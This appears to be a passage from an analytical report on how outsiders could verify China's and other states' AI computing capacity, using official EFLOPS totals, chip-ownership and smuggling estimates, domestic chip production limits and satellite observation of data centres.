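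Changes in coverage could also distort the growth within the newer series. MIIT's 146 per cent implies a total of about 1,054 EFLOPS in September 2025. The total then rose by about 536 EFLOPS in the last quarter of 2025, compared with about 300 in each of the next two quarters. Owners may have rushed to finish sites before the year ended, or officials may have found existing machines they had previously missed, which would raise the total without any new chips.

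Official bodies gave different totals for June 2026. The head of the National Institute of Data Development announced 2,400 EFLOPS (Internet Info Agency, 2026), 215 more than MIIT's figure for the same date. At 16-bit precision, the difference equals the capacity of about 217,000 H100s. A verifier who took June's total from MIIT and July's from the National Data Administration would calculate 265 EFLOPS of growth in a month, but much of that might come from switching sources.

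### Converting EFLOPS into chips

One EFLOPS is 1,000 PFLOPS, so the March total is 1,882,000 PFLOPS. An H100 has a peak of 0.989 PFLOPS at 16-bit precision without sparsity.

> 1,882,000 PFLOPS ÷ 0.989 PFLOPS per H100 ≈ 1.9 million H100s

The machines on the Pengcheng platform account for about 1.39 million of these, and the rest for 0.52 million.

This result differs from Epoch AI's H100-equivalents because Epoch compares chips at 8-bit precision where it can. A chip that cannot calculate at 8 bits counts half as much on Epoch's measure as it does here. If no Chinese chip could calculate at 8 bits, the March total would be 0.95 million H100-equivalents on Epoch's measure. Comparisons between the official total and independent estimates of China's chip stock need to account for this difference.

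Sparsity could halve the estimate again. It is unclear from the announcements whether owners reported speeds with or without sparsity, and chip makers often advertise the higher figure, which includes it. If both problems affected every chip, the total would fall to about 0.48 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the original estimate.

Owners could also report the wrong precision. *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代* (杨, 2026) describes a Huawei machine with 1,024 processors, rated at 1 EFLOPS at 8 bits and 2 EFLOPS at 4 bits. Its 16-bit speed is probably about half an EFLOPS. An owner who copied the 4-bit rating into a form that asked for the 16-bit one would overstate the machine's speed about fourfold.

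Even a correct total of peak speeds is a poor measure of useful work. Older chips count towards the total at their full rating for as long as their owner includes them, even if they sit idle because newer machines have replaced them. The official statistics do not directly measure use. 周 and 唐 give a national rate of 71.4 per cent for the end of June 2026, but this is the share of rack space that holds equipment, and that equipment can be switched off.

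Some of the capacity is also unsuited to training large models. The 2023 plan defines an intelligent computing centre broadly enough to include chips that only run finished models. According to CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power* (2026), China had 52 facilities with more than 10,000 AI processors each in mid-2026. If each had exactly 10,000 processors, all as fast as an H100, they would supply 514 EFLOPS, less than a quarter of MIIT's total for June. The real share could be higher, because some sites are much larger, or lower, because many Chinese processors are slower. CAICT considers clusters of about 10,000 processors necessary for training large general models from scratch, and smaller centres sufficient for adapting or running them. A developer might still train a large model by linking several smaller centres, so a verifier shouldn't ignore them.

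Double counting is harder to measure. The city of Hohhot advertises more than 125 EFLOPS, 96 per cent of it intelligent computing, according to 廉 (2026). These machines are part of the Inner Mongolia hub and belong to companies with headquarters elsewhere. If a company reports them to the authorities in Beijing and the site operator reports them in Hohhot, the national total could include them twice. The announcements do not explain how officials remove duplicates.

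Most of these problems would make the 1.9 million figure too high, but unreported machines would make it too low, and those are the machines a verifier most wants to find.

### Why the missing 28 per cent is not hidden computing

In March about 512 EFLOPS of China's computing capacity, or 28 per cent of the national total, was outside the Pengcheng platform. The government had already included this capacity in the published total, so it is not secret. A secret cluster would most likely be missing from both the national total and the platform's figure. The share outside the platform therefore cannot be used to estimate how much computing China hides, if it hides any.

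Computing can be absent from government platforms for ordinary reasons. A state plan, *算力互联互通行动计划*, aims to link the public computing of leading companies by 2026 and most other public computing only by 2028. Some local schemes are voluntary. 上海市数据局's *关于征集第一批算力生态合作伙伴的通知* (2026) invited owners of computing in Shanghai to apply to join the city's platforms, on condition that they report the type and scale of their machines. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Computing power paradigm shift spurs Shanghai's AI infrastructure push* (2026) gives the city's capacity as more than 120 EFLOPS, with nearly 20 on its municipal platform. By the city's own published figures, more than four-fifths of its AI computing is therefore outside that platform.

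The gap between China's announced total and the capacity linked to the Pengcheng platform has since widened. Between March and July the total rose by about 570 EFLOPS, but the platform gained only 80, so its share fell from 72 to 59 per cent. Owners probably switched on new clusters faster than engineers could link them to the platform. Concealment is much less likely, because the announced total included the added unlinked capacity, which is equivalent to half a million H100s.

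The total may still be incomplete, because the announcements do not specify whether it includes machines belonging to the People's Liberation Army. If the army rents from a telecom company, the total probably counts that computing as part of the company's capacity. If the army owns a cluster on a base, it may never have reported the machines to a civilian ministry. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would add 9.9 EFLOPS, or 0.5 per cent of the March total. Official bodies disagreed in June by more than twenty times that amount, so even if officials reported the national total honestly, nobody could tell from it whether such a cluster was included.

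### "Dark compute" and the Top500

A vice-minister announced the 1,882 EFLOPS figure at a press conference. In April 2026 The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates*, originally from the South China Morning Post, compared that figure with China's entries in the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. Although the figure was public, the article suggested that China might have a "dark pool" of computing thousands of times larger than its public reports indicate.

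The ratio also compares different quantities. It implies about 0.31 EFLOPS for China's Top500 machines (1,882 divided by 6,000), and the Top500 measures the speed each machine reaches on a standard test in 64-bit arithmetic. The national total of 1,882 EFLOPS is for 16-bit arithmetic and appears to add up peak ratings. The article acknowledges the difference in precision and estimates that the national total would be 120 to 230 EFLOPS on the Top500's standard, which reduces the ratio to between about 380 and 730.

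Even this adjustment may be too generous. At the 64-bit rating of 34 TFLOPS given earlier, 1.9 million H100s would supply about 65 EFLOPS, roughly 200 times the Top500 figure. Many AI chips are weaker still at 64 bits. The same careless comparison can make the United States look just as secretive, because the 2,200 EFLOPS that NVIDIA advertises for two machines at Argonne National Laboratory exceeds China's national total for March.

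The remaining ratio mostly reflects who enters the Top500, a voluntary ranking that was not designed to count all AI computing. Cloud companies in either country have little reason to interrupt paid work to run its test.

China's absence from the top of the list does matter for supercomputers. Chinese institutions had been keen to take part, but Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the ranking, said in 2023 that China had stopped submitting its most advanced machines amid political tensions and American export controls. By November 2025 the fastest Chinese machine on the list was below 0.1 EFLOPS, and Dongarra thought China probably had much faster ones.

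Chinese scientists disclosed one of these machines in a paper that won the 2021 Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing. The team simulated a quantum circuit on a new Sunway machine that its owners had not entered in the Top500, and reported a sustained speed of 1.2 EFLOPS at 32 bits on almost 42 million processor cores. Scientists who want credit for a record calculation have to describe the machine that ran it, so a government that wants the prestige gives up some secrecy. Such papers can prove that a machine exists and show its minimum size, but they are much less likely to reveal a military cluster whose users publish nothing.

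### Machines that governments announce one by one

China's announcements of some state machines are more detailed than its national totals. A cluster in Zhengzhou, the core node of the national supercomputing network, began trial operation on 5 February 2026 with more than 30,000 Chinese-made AI chips. It had 60,000 by 14 April, according to Xinhua's *China activates its largest scientific intelligent computing cluster* (2026). A verifier could use the location, dates and chip counts to start looking for suppliers' records or a matching building.

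The report does not name the chip model or give its speed. If each chip matched an H100, the cluster would supply about 59 EFLOPS, or 3 per cent of the March total. At a third of that speed it would supply 1 per cent.

By the end of July a larger Chinese cluster was in use. 人民网's *截至6月底全国智能算力规模达到去年同期2.8倍* (2026) reports that the state planning agency announced the first cluster with 100,000 Chinese-made processors, but it doesn't give the cluster's site or owner. The cluster could be an expansion of the Zhengzhou machine or a separate project, so a verifier who adds 60,000 to 100,000 might count the same processors twice.

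The United States is at least as open about its scientific machines. The November 2025 Top500 list ranked El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, first with about 1.8 EFLOPS at 64 bits. Livermore designs nuclear weapons and uses El Capitan mainly to simulate them. The government publishes the computer's speed and location but keeps much of its work secret.

No US government department publishes an equivalent of China's 1,882 EFLOPS figure. The Star says this is because private companies own most of the infrastructure and measure it in different ways. Outside estimates, including Stanford University's, put the American share of the world's AI computing at between 50 and 75 per cent, a range too wide to test a declaration against. An outsider has to build an American total from company accounts and chip sales. That takes more work, but each entry has an owner whose records the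 verifier can examine, whereas the Chinese total cannot be traced to the owners of the computing capacity it counts.

### Foreign companies in "sovereign" computing

A government may call computing sovereign because it is on national territory, even if a foreign company runs it. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) collected public information on 775 data-centre projects outside the United States. Their initial estimate is that American companies operate 48 per cent of these projects, weighted by investment value, which they use as a rough proxy for computing capacity. A few very large projects can dominate such a figure.

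The figure shows that a local data center often has an operator with headquarters, accounts and auditors abroad. If the host government keeps its records secret, the operator may still have invoices for the chips and logs of the hours it sold. The figure covers commercial projects as well as state-supported ones, so it doesn't mean that foreign operators run half of all government computing.

The US government can require an American operator to hand over those records, but a foreign or international inspector would probably need American cooperation to get them. The operator's records would also help little if the government owned the chips and rented only the building. The chips in Zhengzhou are Chinese, so even the manufacturer's sales records are under the jurisdiction of the state that a foreign verifier wants to check.

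## Counting chips from factories, imports and smuggling

China's official capacity totals depend on what owners tell officials. A verifier can also estimate capacity from supply, by counting the chips that factories made and importers brought in, whether or not anyone declared them. The result is a chip balance:

> unexplained remainder = chips made + chips imported − chips exported − chips scrapped − chips located

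Factories have records of the chips they made, and an import normally leaves records with a foreign seller and two customs offices. The number scrapped is the least reliable term because often only the owner can confirm it, so an owner could report 10,000 chips as scrapped and keep running them. The remainder is also a small difference between large estimates, so an error in any of them changes it by the same amount.

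### Who owns the world's AI chips

Epoch AI's estimates of chip ownership are the fullest public data for a world balance. Koopmanschap and Barten drew on them for their figure of 20.2 million chips, 15.7 million of them with a named owner. These figures must be in H100-equivalents, although Koopmanschap and Barten call the units chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. It also puts Chinese customers' share at just over 5 per cent, which fits the 1.12 million that Koopmanschap and Barten list under China.

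When missing computing power is measured in H100-equivalents, the number of chips a verifier should look for depends on the type of chip. Epoch AI's data counts about 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at a data centre in Abilene, Texas, as 250,000 H100-equivalents. A million missing H100-equivalents could therefore be 400,000 Blackwells, or about two million of Huawei's latest processors, which are half as fast as an H100.

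Most of these figures are estimates rather than totals from invoices. For Nvidia, Epoch AI converts the company's revenue into a number of chips using average prices, then divides the chips among customers. Nvidia has said that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue, and financial analysts estimate each customer's share. Epoch AI uses its judgement to adjust these shares. For example, it raised Meta's 2025 share from about 11 to about 13 per cent because the lower figure implied that the proportion of Meta's capital spending going to Nvidia had fallen during an AI building boom.

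The method can be precise when a company publishes enough. CoreWeave reported 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024 in its listing documents, and it has reported its power capacity every quarter since. From these figures, Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave owned 852,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 811,000 to 866,000. Its researchers checked the estimate by multiplying the chips in operation by typical rental prices, and the result was within about 3 per cent of CoreWeave's actual revenue. A military command has no listing documents or rental revenue, so a verifier could neither make the estimate nor check it in this way.

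Knowing who owns chips does not tell a verifier where they are. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has identified the facilities that house only about 3 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents with a known owner, or 15 per cent. That project looked only for very large sites, and a wider search would find more.

The total is also a year old. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than the world's stock at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts shipments by Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, at another 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. About 17 per cent of the 2025 total belonged to small or unknown owners outside the China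 category. If that share holds, Nvidia's 2026 shipments would by themselves roughly double these owners' holdings, from 3.4 million to about 7 million H100-equivalents, even with no increase in concealment.

### Why a million missing chips is a loose bound

Koopmanschap and Barten use the balance to estimate the size of the largest possible hidden cluster. They expect that further research could trace much of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, leaving "on the order of a million" unaccounted for. A hidden cluster could then contain at most about a million chips. They call this a rough upper bound, and the true maximum could be higher or lower.

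The figure of one million is probably far too high as an estimate of a real cluster's size, because it assumes that one owner holds every untraced chip in one place. Dozens of small cloud companies probably hold most of them, and others are in warehouses or with companies that assemble servers. The figure is also a forecast of how many chips researchers would still fail to trace after a more thorough search, which nobody has yet done. One per cent of the world total is about 200,000 H100-equivalents, so a few adjustments like the one to Meta's share could create or eliminate a remainder of that size.

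This limit may be too low, though, because a state could hide a project on chips that already have a named owner. The 100,000 GPUs that Amazon and Nvidia plan to install for classified American work will appear in the data as Amazon's, so they won't be counted in the remainder. The data names no individual owners for the 1.12 million under China, so a Chinese military cluster bought from Huawei could be among them.

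The starting total has gaps too. Epoch AI's sales data cover chips from Amazon, AMD, Cambricon, Google, Huawei and Nvidia. They would omit processors that an intelligence agency in either country commissioned for itself, as well as chips from smaller Chinese designers such as Biren. The ownership totals also exclude Nvidia's undelivered inventory, which was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025.

### Two models of smuggling

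Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The 1.12 million excludes chips smuggled in breach of those rules, because Epoch AI counts only official sales and Chinese-made chips in that category. Epoch AI originally counted most smuggled chips under small and unknown owners, but now shows them separately.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It bases this estimate on two models, one counting chips that left legitimate supply and the other counting chips on sale in China. Every smuggled chip should pass through both stages, so the models should roughly agree.

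The diversion model begins with public allegations, mostly from American indictments and newspaper investigations:

> smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

Two cases account for nine-tenths of the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents in the allegations. In one, US prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers, which Epoch AI converts to 141,000 H100-equivalents. The indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth in China, though other passages suggest that at least half of the diverted servers arrived there.

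The other case is a chip balance for one company. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia's survey of its sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. The remaining 50,000 are equivalent to 111,000 H100s. The gap does not prove that any of them went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did. Even with the seller's delivery records and a survey of the buyer's data centres, this balance, the best available for a single company, left more than a third of the chips unexplained.

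The last term of the formula matters most. Epoch AI assumes that authorities and journalists have detected between 10 and 80 per cent of smuggling, with a median of about 25 per cent. (A footnote gives the top of the range as 60 per cent.) Nobody has measured this rate. Epoch AI based its estimate partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and set it higher than the rates for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments.

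The diversion model's estimate depends heavily on the assumed detection rate. Its median is about 530,000 H100-equivalents. By a rough calculation, a detection rate of 25 per cent means that about 133,000 of these were both detected and delivered. If the true rate were 10 per cent, the same evidence would imply a total of 1.3 million, and at 80 per cent only 166,000. This eightfold spread covers most of the model's published interval. The assumed accuracy of the allegations, between 61 and 94 per cent, changes the estimate by a factor of only 1.5.

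The resale model uses reporting on the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal:

> smuggled chips = number of vendors × chips sold per vendor ÷ share sold through vendors

Epoch AI assumes there were 38 to 150 vendors in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, most of them selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. One vendor's sales could therefore vary nearly sixtyfold, but the total for dozens of vendors would vary proportionally much less unless their sales were all high or all low in the same year, which the model allows for. Epoch AI then assumes that vendors handle about 82 per cent of the trade.

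| Model | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The combined interval is narrower than either of the others because Epoch AI averages random draws from the two models, and independent errors partly cancel. But the errors may not be fully independent, because some cases appear in both sets of evidence and both sets depend on what investigators managed to find. The true uncertainty is probably greater than the table shows.

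The agreement between Epoch AI's resale model and two earlier smuggling estimates adds limited confidence because the three are not independent. Grunewald and Fist, at the Center for a New American Security, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk started from that figure and later estimated a cumulative 452,000 H100-equivalents. The Grunewald and Fist estimate also strongly influenced Epoch AI's model.

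*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) gives a newer, higher figure. It cites data from SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, showing that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China. At Epoch AI's estimates of power per installed chip, that would be about a million H100s, or 720,000 Blackwells equivalent to 1.8 million H100s. The claim dates from December 2026 and may include most of another year's shipments, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the median of 660,000, but it makes the lower end of the interval look unlikely.

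Both models are weakest for military buyers. Vendors are partly visible because they have to attract customers, but an army that arranged its own supply would not need to advertise. Epoch AI acknowledges that journalists find such internal arrangements much harder to discover. The allowance for trade outside the market, about 18 per cent of the total, is an assumption. At the median it amounts to roughly 120,000 H100-equivalents, enough for several large military clusters, and there is no evidence of who holds them.

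### What customs records can add

A verifier can use trade statistics to estimate imports, but chips often cross borders inside other goods. *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, reports that the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips of all kinds and makes about 10 per cent, but records only 3 per cent of world chip imports. Most of the difference arrives inside phones, computers and appliances. AI chips usually travel in servers, so a verifier who looked only under the customs heading for semiconductors would miss most of them.

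Server statistics are more useful, especially when two countries record the same trade. According to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference was spent on servers at the same price per unit of computing as in the Supermicro case, it would have bought about 180,000 H100-equivalents, a little over a quarter of the median smuggling estimate. Customs offices can also disagree because they value goods differently or name a different country of origin, but these differences rarely make one country's figure six times the other's.

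The larger figure came from Chinese customs, which had no reason to conceal the shipments because the importers were not breaking Chinese law. This data is useful evidence from the state being checked, but China could stop publishing it. Many countries also leave military goods out of their trade statistics.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* draws on a newer dataset that combines customs records with domestic production. It finds that 72 per cent of the AI computing supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. The ownership data give a similar share for China, with 1.12 million official and domestic H100-equivalents and 660,000 smuggled ones making up about 9 per cent of the 20.2 million total. The two results would not match exactly even if both were perfectly accurate, because they cover slightly different dates and the first counts computing by location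 while the second counts it by owner.

A balance can reveal little about the American government's own computing. The same 72 per cent, applied to the 2025 total, comes to about 14.5 million H100-equivalents. An error of 1 per cent would be 145,000, about as many as a very large classified cluster would hold.

Purchasing records can sometimes identify a state buyer. C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, examined six months of Chinese government records. It found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, and that most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry (C4ADS, 2026). The records show that these institutions still obtain the chips and sometimes document the purchase. The 56 chips are less than 0.01 per cent of the estimated smuggled total, but C4ADS counted only chips that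 the documents named, and its researchers consider the result an underestimate.

### Chips made in China

A verifier can estimate how many chips domestic factories can make. The factories print many copies of a circuit, called dies, on a silicon wafer and discard those that don't work. The share that works is the yield.

> chips the wafers allow = wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip

Making a finished AI chip takes a processor, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and a packaging line to join them. HBM consists of stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data. The scarcest of the three limits how many finished chips can be made.

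Huawei's Ascend chips are China's leading AI processors, and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, manufactures most of the new ones. The Ascend 950 contains two dies of about 400 square millimetres each. A standard wafer holds about 140 of these dies. At a hypothetical yield of 40 per cent, each wafer would supply 56 working dies, enough for 28 chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively puts SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, up from 45,000 at the end of 2025. If SMIC used all of that capacity for the Ascend 950, it could make about 20 million chips a year at that yield.

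Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend chips, nearly double the 800,000 of 2025. At the yield above, those would need only about 4,500 wafers a month. Wafers are therefore not what limits production, and an estimate based on them alone would be more than ten times too high. The limit is memory. Epoch AI builds its total from the memory that Huawei could get:

| Ascend chips in 2026 | Number | Source of memory | Where records of the memory are |
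|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | China |
| 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | Partly South Korea |
| 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC | China |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | Partly abroad |

CXMT and XMC are Chinese memory makers. The mix is uncertain, but the total matches the 1.5 million that the Wall Street Journal reported for Huawei's own plans. The total is about 880,000 H100-equivalents in computing power, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's expected output.

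The last column matters most to a verifier. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, found processor dies from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Those suppliers know how many parts they sold, even if they did not know the final customer. Before American controls tightened in December 2024, Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks, enough for roughly one to two million Ascend chips, according to Epoch AI. Foreign sales records could therefore set an upper bound on much of Huawei's output up to 2025 without Beijing's help.

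That ceiling is disappearing. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. About 990,000 of the year's 1.5 million chips probably already use memory whose sales records exist only in China. SMIC is also replacing TSMC as the source of the dies. CXMT was starting about 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis forecasts 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Outsiders would also have to estimate the yield at each stage. Packaging is just as hard to observe, because larger packages fail more often and manufacturers don't publish their failure rates.

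Foreign records of machinery sales will stay useful for longer. SMIC still depends on imported lithography machines, which print the circuits, and Epoch AI doubts that China will produce its own advanced versions before 2030. The number of machines sold to SMIC limits how many wafers it can process. But a limit of 20 million chips is of little use for checking an output of 1.5 million.

Estimates for other Chinese designers rest on less evidence. Baidu, Alibaba, Cambricon and Biren are all increasing production of their own AI chips, and they compete with Huawei for the same high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will get 75 per cent of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65 per cent in 2028. If Huawei gets less, it makes fewer chips, but other companies use the memory to make theirs. It is therefore safer to base a national count on the total memory supply than on Huawei's sales.

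China's exports of AI chips have been close to zero, and Epoch AI assigns all Ascend chips to Chinese customers. This may change, because Malaysia is considering Huawei chips for a government-backed AI project, according to Semafor's *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips despite US warnings* (2026), and would be the first foreign government known to choose them over American ones. Exports would slightly complicate the count of China's chips. They would also give a verifier a new source of evidence, the importing country's own records of the number, models and prices of the Huawei chips it received.

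### Comparing supply with the official total

The supply estimates can now be set against the capacity that Beijing announces. At the end of 2025 the Chinese balance looked roughly like this:

| Source of chips in China | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's official sales | 0.40 million |
| Huawei and other recorded suppliers | 0.72 million |
| Smuggled | 0.66 million (0.29 to 1.6 million) |
| Total | 1.78 million (about 1.4 to 2.7 million) |

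The second row is the 1.12 million minus Nvidia's sales. The range for the total reflects only the uncertainty about smuggling. Epoch AI also describes the smuggled chips as roughly a third of China's total, which implies a total of nearly 2 million. A fair central figure is about 1.9 million.

China's official total was 1,590 EFLOPS in December 2025, equal to about 1.6 million H100s at 16 bits, and 1,882 EFLOPS in March 2026, equal to about 1.9 million. The March figure may be the better comparison, since chips can take months to enter use after delivery. Two methods that share almost no data therefore give nearly the same result.

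Some of this agreement is luck. The two counts use different precisions, and if no chip in China were faster at 8 bits than at 16, the March total would be only 0.95 million on the supply estimate's measure. Owners of smuggled chips might also prefer not to report them, and without those chips the supply estimate falls to 1.12 million, well below the official figure.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. This includes computing that Chinese companies rent in other countries, which is not part of either of the other totals. Rented computing is a large category. Smuggled and remotely accessed chips together are probably almost half of the AI computing available to China, according to *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). Rented computing is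 easier to verify than smuggled chips because a state that rents machines abroad leaves commercial records with a foreign cloud company.

Growth in the official total is a harder test than its level, because subtracting an earlier total from a later one removes old errors present in both. From June 2025 to March 2026, the total rose by 1,094 EFLOPS, equal to about 1.1 million H100s. The table compares this rise and two others with estimated supply. The supply estimates assume that Huawei's output was steady within each year, its 2025 chips were all 910Cs at about 0.8 H100-equivalents each, and smuggling continued at the 2025 rate of 480,000 a year.

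| Period | Official rise, in H100s | Huawei's output | Smuggled chips | Share of rise explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 to March 2026 | 1.11 million | 0.54 million | 0.36 million | 81 per cent |
| October to December 2025 only | 0.54 million | 0.16 million | 0.12 million | 52 per cent |
| April to September 2026 | 0.72 million | 0.44 million | 0.24 million | 95 per cent |

Supply could therefore explain most or possibly all of the nine-month rise. Epoch AI's interval for smuggling in 2025 is 189,000 to 1.29 million, so total supply over the nine months could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.5 million. Chips from other Chinese designers, and chips bought earlier but installed late, could account for the rest of the rise.

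Supply at the estimated rates would explain only about half of the jump in the official total in the last quarter of 2025, but it explains nearly all of the growth in mid-2026. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reported in November 2025 that the market research firm IDC had projected 1,037 EFLOPS for the end of that year. The official total was 53 per cent higher. A change in what officials counted is a likelier explanation than a rush of new chips, because scarce memory makes it hard to raise production so suddenly.

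The agreement between the supply estimate and the official total doesn't show whether the army has secret computing. Suppose the People's Liberation Army has a secret cluster of 20,000 H100-equivalents. If it bought Huawei chips and did not report them, the supply estimate includes them and the official total does not, but the difference is only about 1 per cent, far less than the uncertainty in either figure. If a telecom company owns the machines and reports them, both totals include them. If the chips came from production that outsiders never noticed, neither total includes them. The totals would agree about equally well in all three cases, and also if the cluster didn't exist.

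There is one published number for something close to military use, from a second ChinaTalk analysis that estimates China's computing from demand. The analysis assigns 45,000 H100-equivalents to government surveillance, military-adjacent AI and industrial systems together, and lists these uses among the hardest to estimate. This is less than 3 per cent of the 1.9 million estimated above, so the true figure could be several times higher and the difference would still be within the uncertainty of the total.

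Locating chips would help more than counting them again. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre near Hohhot with an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, which would account for about 4 per cent of China's unexplained balance. Researchers have documented few other Chinese sites this well. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who use Epoch AI's data on individual clusters, treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because coverage is limited. Most of China's balance consists of chips that probably exist at sites outsiders have not yet identified.

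### Can a secret programme avoid traceable suppliers?

A chip balance can still help detect a secret programme if that programme had to buy from suppliers who keep records. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty under which intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would find existing chips by combining supply-chain records with power monitoring, inspections and whistleblowers, and would then track every new chip from the factory. They consider this practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and advanced AI needs thousands of them. By the same reasoning, even a classified programme probably got its chips from the ordinary supply chain, because it had no other source.

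The case for counting state-owned chips through the commercial supply chain is persuasive for most chips in use today. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines. Even an intelligence agency with a secret budget can't build its own version of that industry. Known state purchases have also gone through commercial suppliers. American agencies get classified computing from Amazon, and Chinese military bodies and universities have bought Nvidia chips through ordinary contracts.

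Records that could reveal a purchase do not always identify the buyer. Nvidia may know only which company assembled the servers. Smuggling can also take chips away from the recorded customer. The low end of the estimated range for smuggled chips is 290,000 H100-equivalents, despite an American enforcement effort aimed at those chips. In the United States, a supplier working under a national security directive may lawfully keep a sale out of its accounts. A Chinese verifier would also need records from Taiwan, South Korea and American companies, and has no obvious way to compel any of them to provide those records.

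The argument will also hold in China only for a limited time. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody can currently build a covert factory for leading AI chips, because such a plant is too large and complex. But a government that directs its own chip industry doesn't need a covert factory. It can take chips from a known one and instruct the factory, the memory maker and the packaging company to record slightly lower output. Their records would then agree, and no foreign seller's records would contradict them.

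As chip production grows, a cluster of a given size becomes a smaller share of the total. Epoch AI's central estimate is that Huawei could produce about a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028 using only Chinese memory. A cluster of 20,000 H100-equivalents would be 2 per cent of that, much less than the uncertainty from yield alone. In a deliberately optimistic scenario for 2030, with Chinese memory production 18 times its level at the end of 2026, Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million a year, and the same cluster would be less than one day's production.

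Supply-side evidence is best for chips that already exist. A verifier can still estimate China's starting stock from records of foreign sales of processors, memory and dies before 2026, and the sellers can preserve those records whether or not a treaty follows. For chips made entirely in China after the foreign parts run out, a verifier would need production counts from inside the factories.

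## What satellites, heat and electricity can show from outside

A state that makes its own chips may leave no foreign record of them, but it still has to house them, power them and remove their heat. Other governments can look for the buildings, power supplies and heat with their own satellites and sensors, which arms-control treaties call national technical means. Researchers do similar work with commercial images, and their published errors give some idea of how well the method works.

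### What each signal measures

Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory in an ordinary optical image. Cooling units, which look like rectangular boxes with fans on top, stand around the building or on its roof. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in rows along the walls. A substation connects the site to the grid. In the United States it is usually an open slab covered with electrical equipment, but in China it is often inside a plain building with only the cables visible.

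Cooling is the most useful of the three. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the capacity of the cooling plant roughly indicates how much power the site can use. The generators give a second estimate because owners often size them to carry the whole load, though this is less true of the largest AI sites. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellite have pixels ten metres wide, which is enough to show when land was cleared and when a roof went up. Counting cooling fans requires commercial images with pixels of about 30 centimetres or less.

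This equipment indicates capacity, but a finished site can stand idle. Optical images contain a few clues to whether it is running. At one Meta site in Utah, they showed cars parked at the entrances and coloured streaks on many cooling fans. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* treats these as strong evidence that two buildings were operating. Turning fan blades produce the streaks because a satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment.

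Thermal sensors can show activity because they measure the radiation from warm surfaces. Electricity records measure activity most directly. Unlike an office or a shop, a data centre has a high load that changes little between day and night. But an outsider can see the records only if the utility hands them over.

### From cooling fans to chips

Epoch AI first identifies the type of cooling unit and counts the units. It then estimates each unit's capacity from features such as the number and diameter of its fans, using a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of products. Two formulas convert the result into chips:

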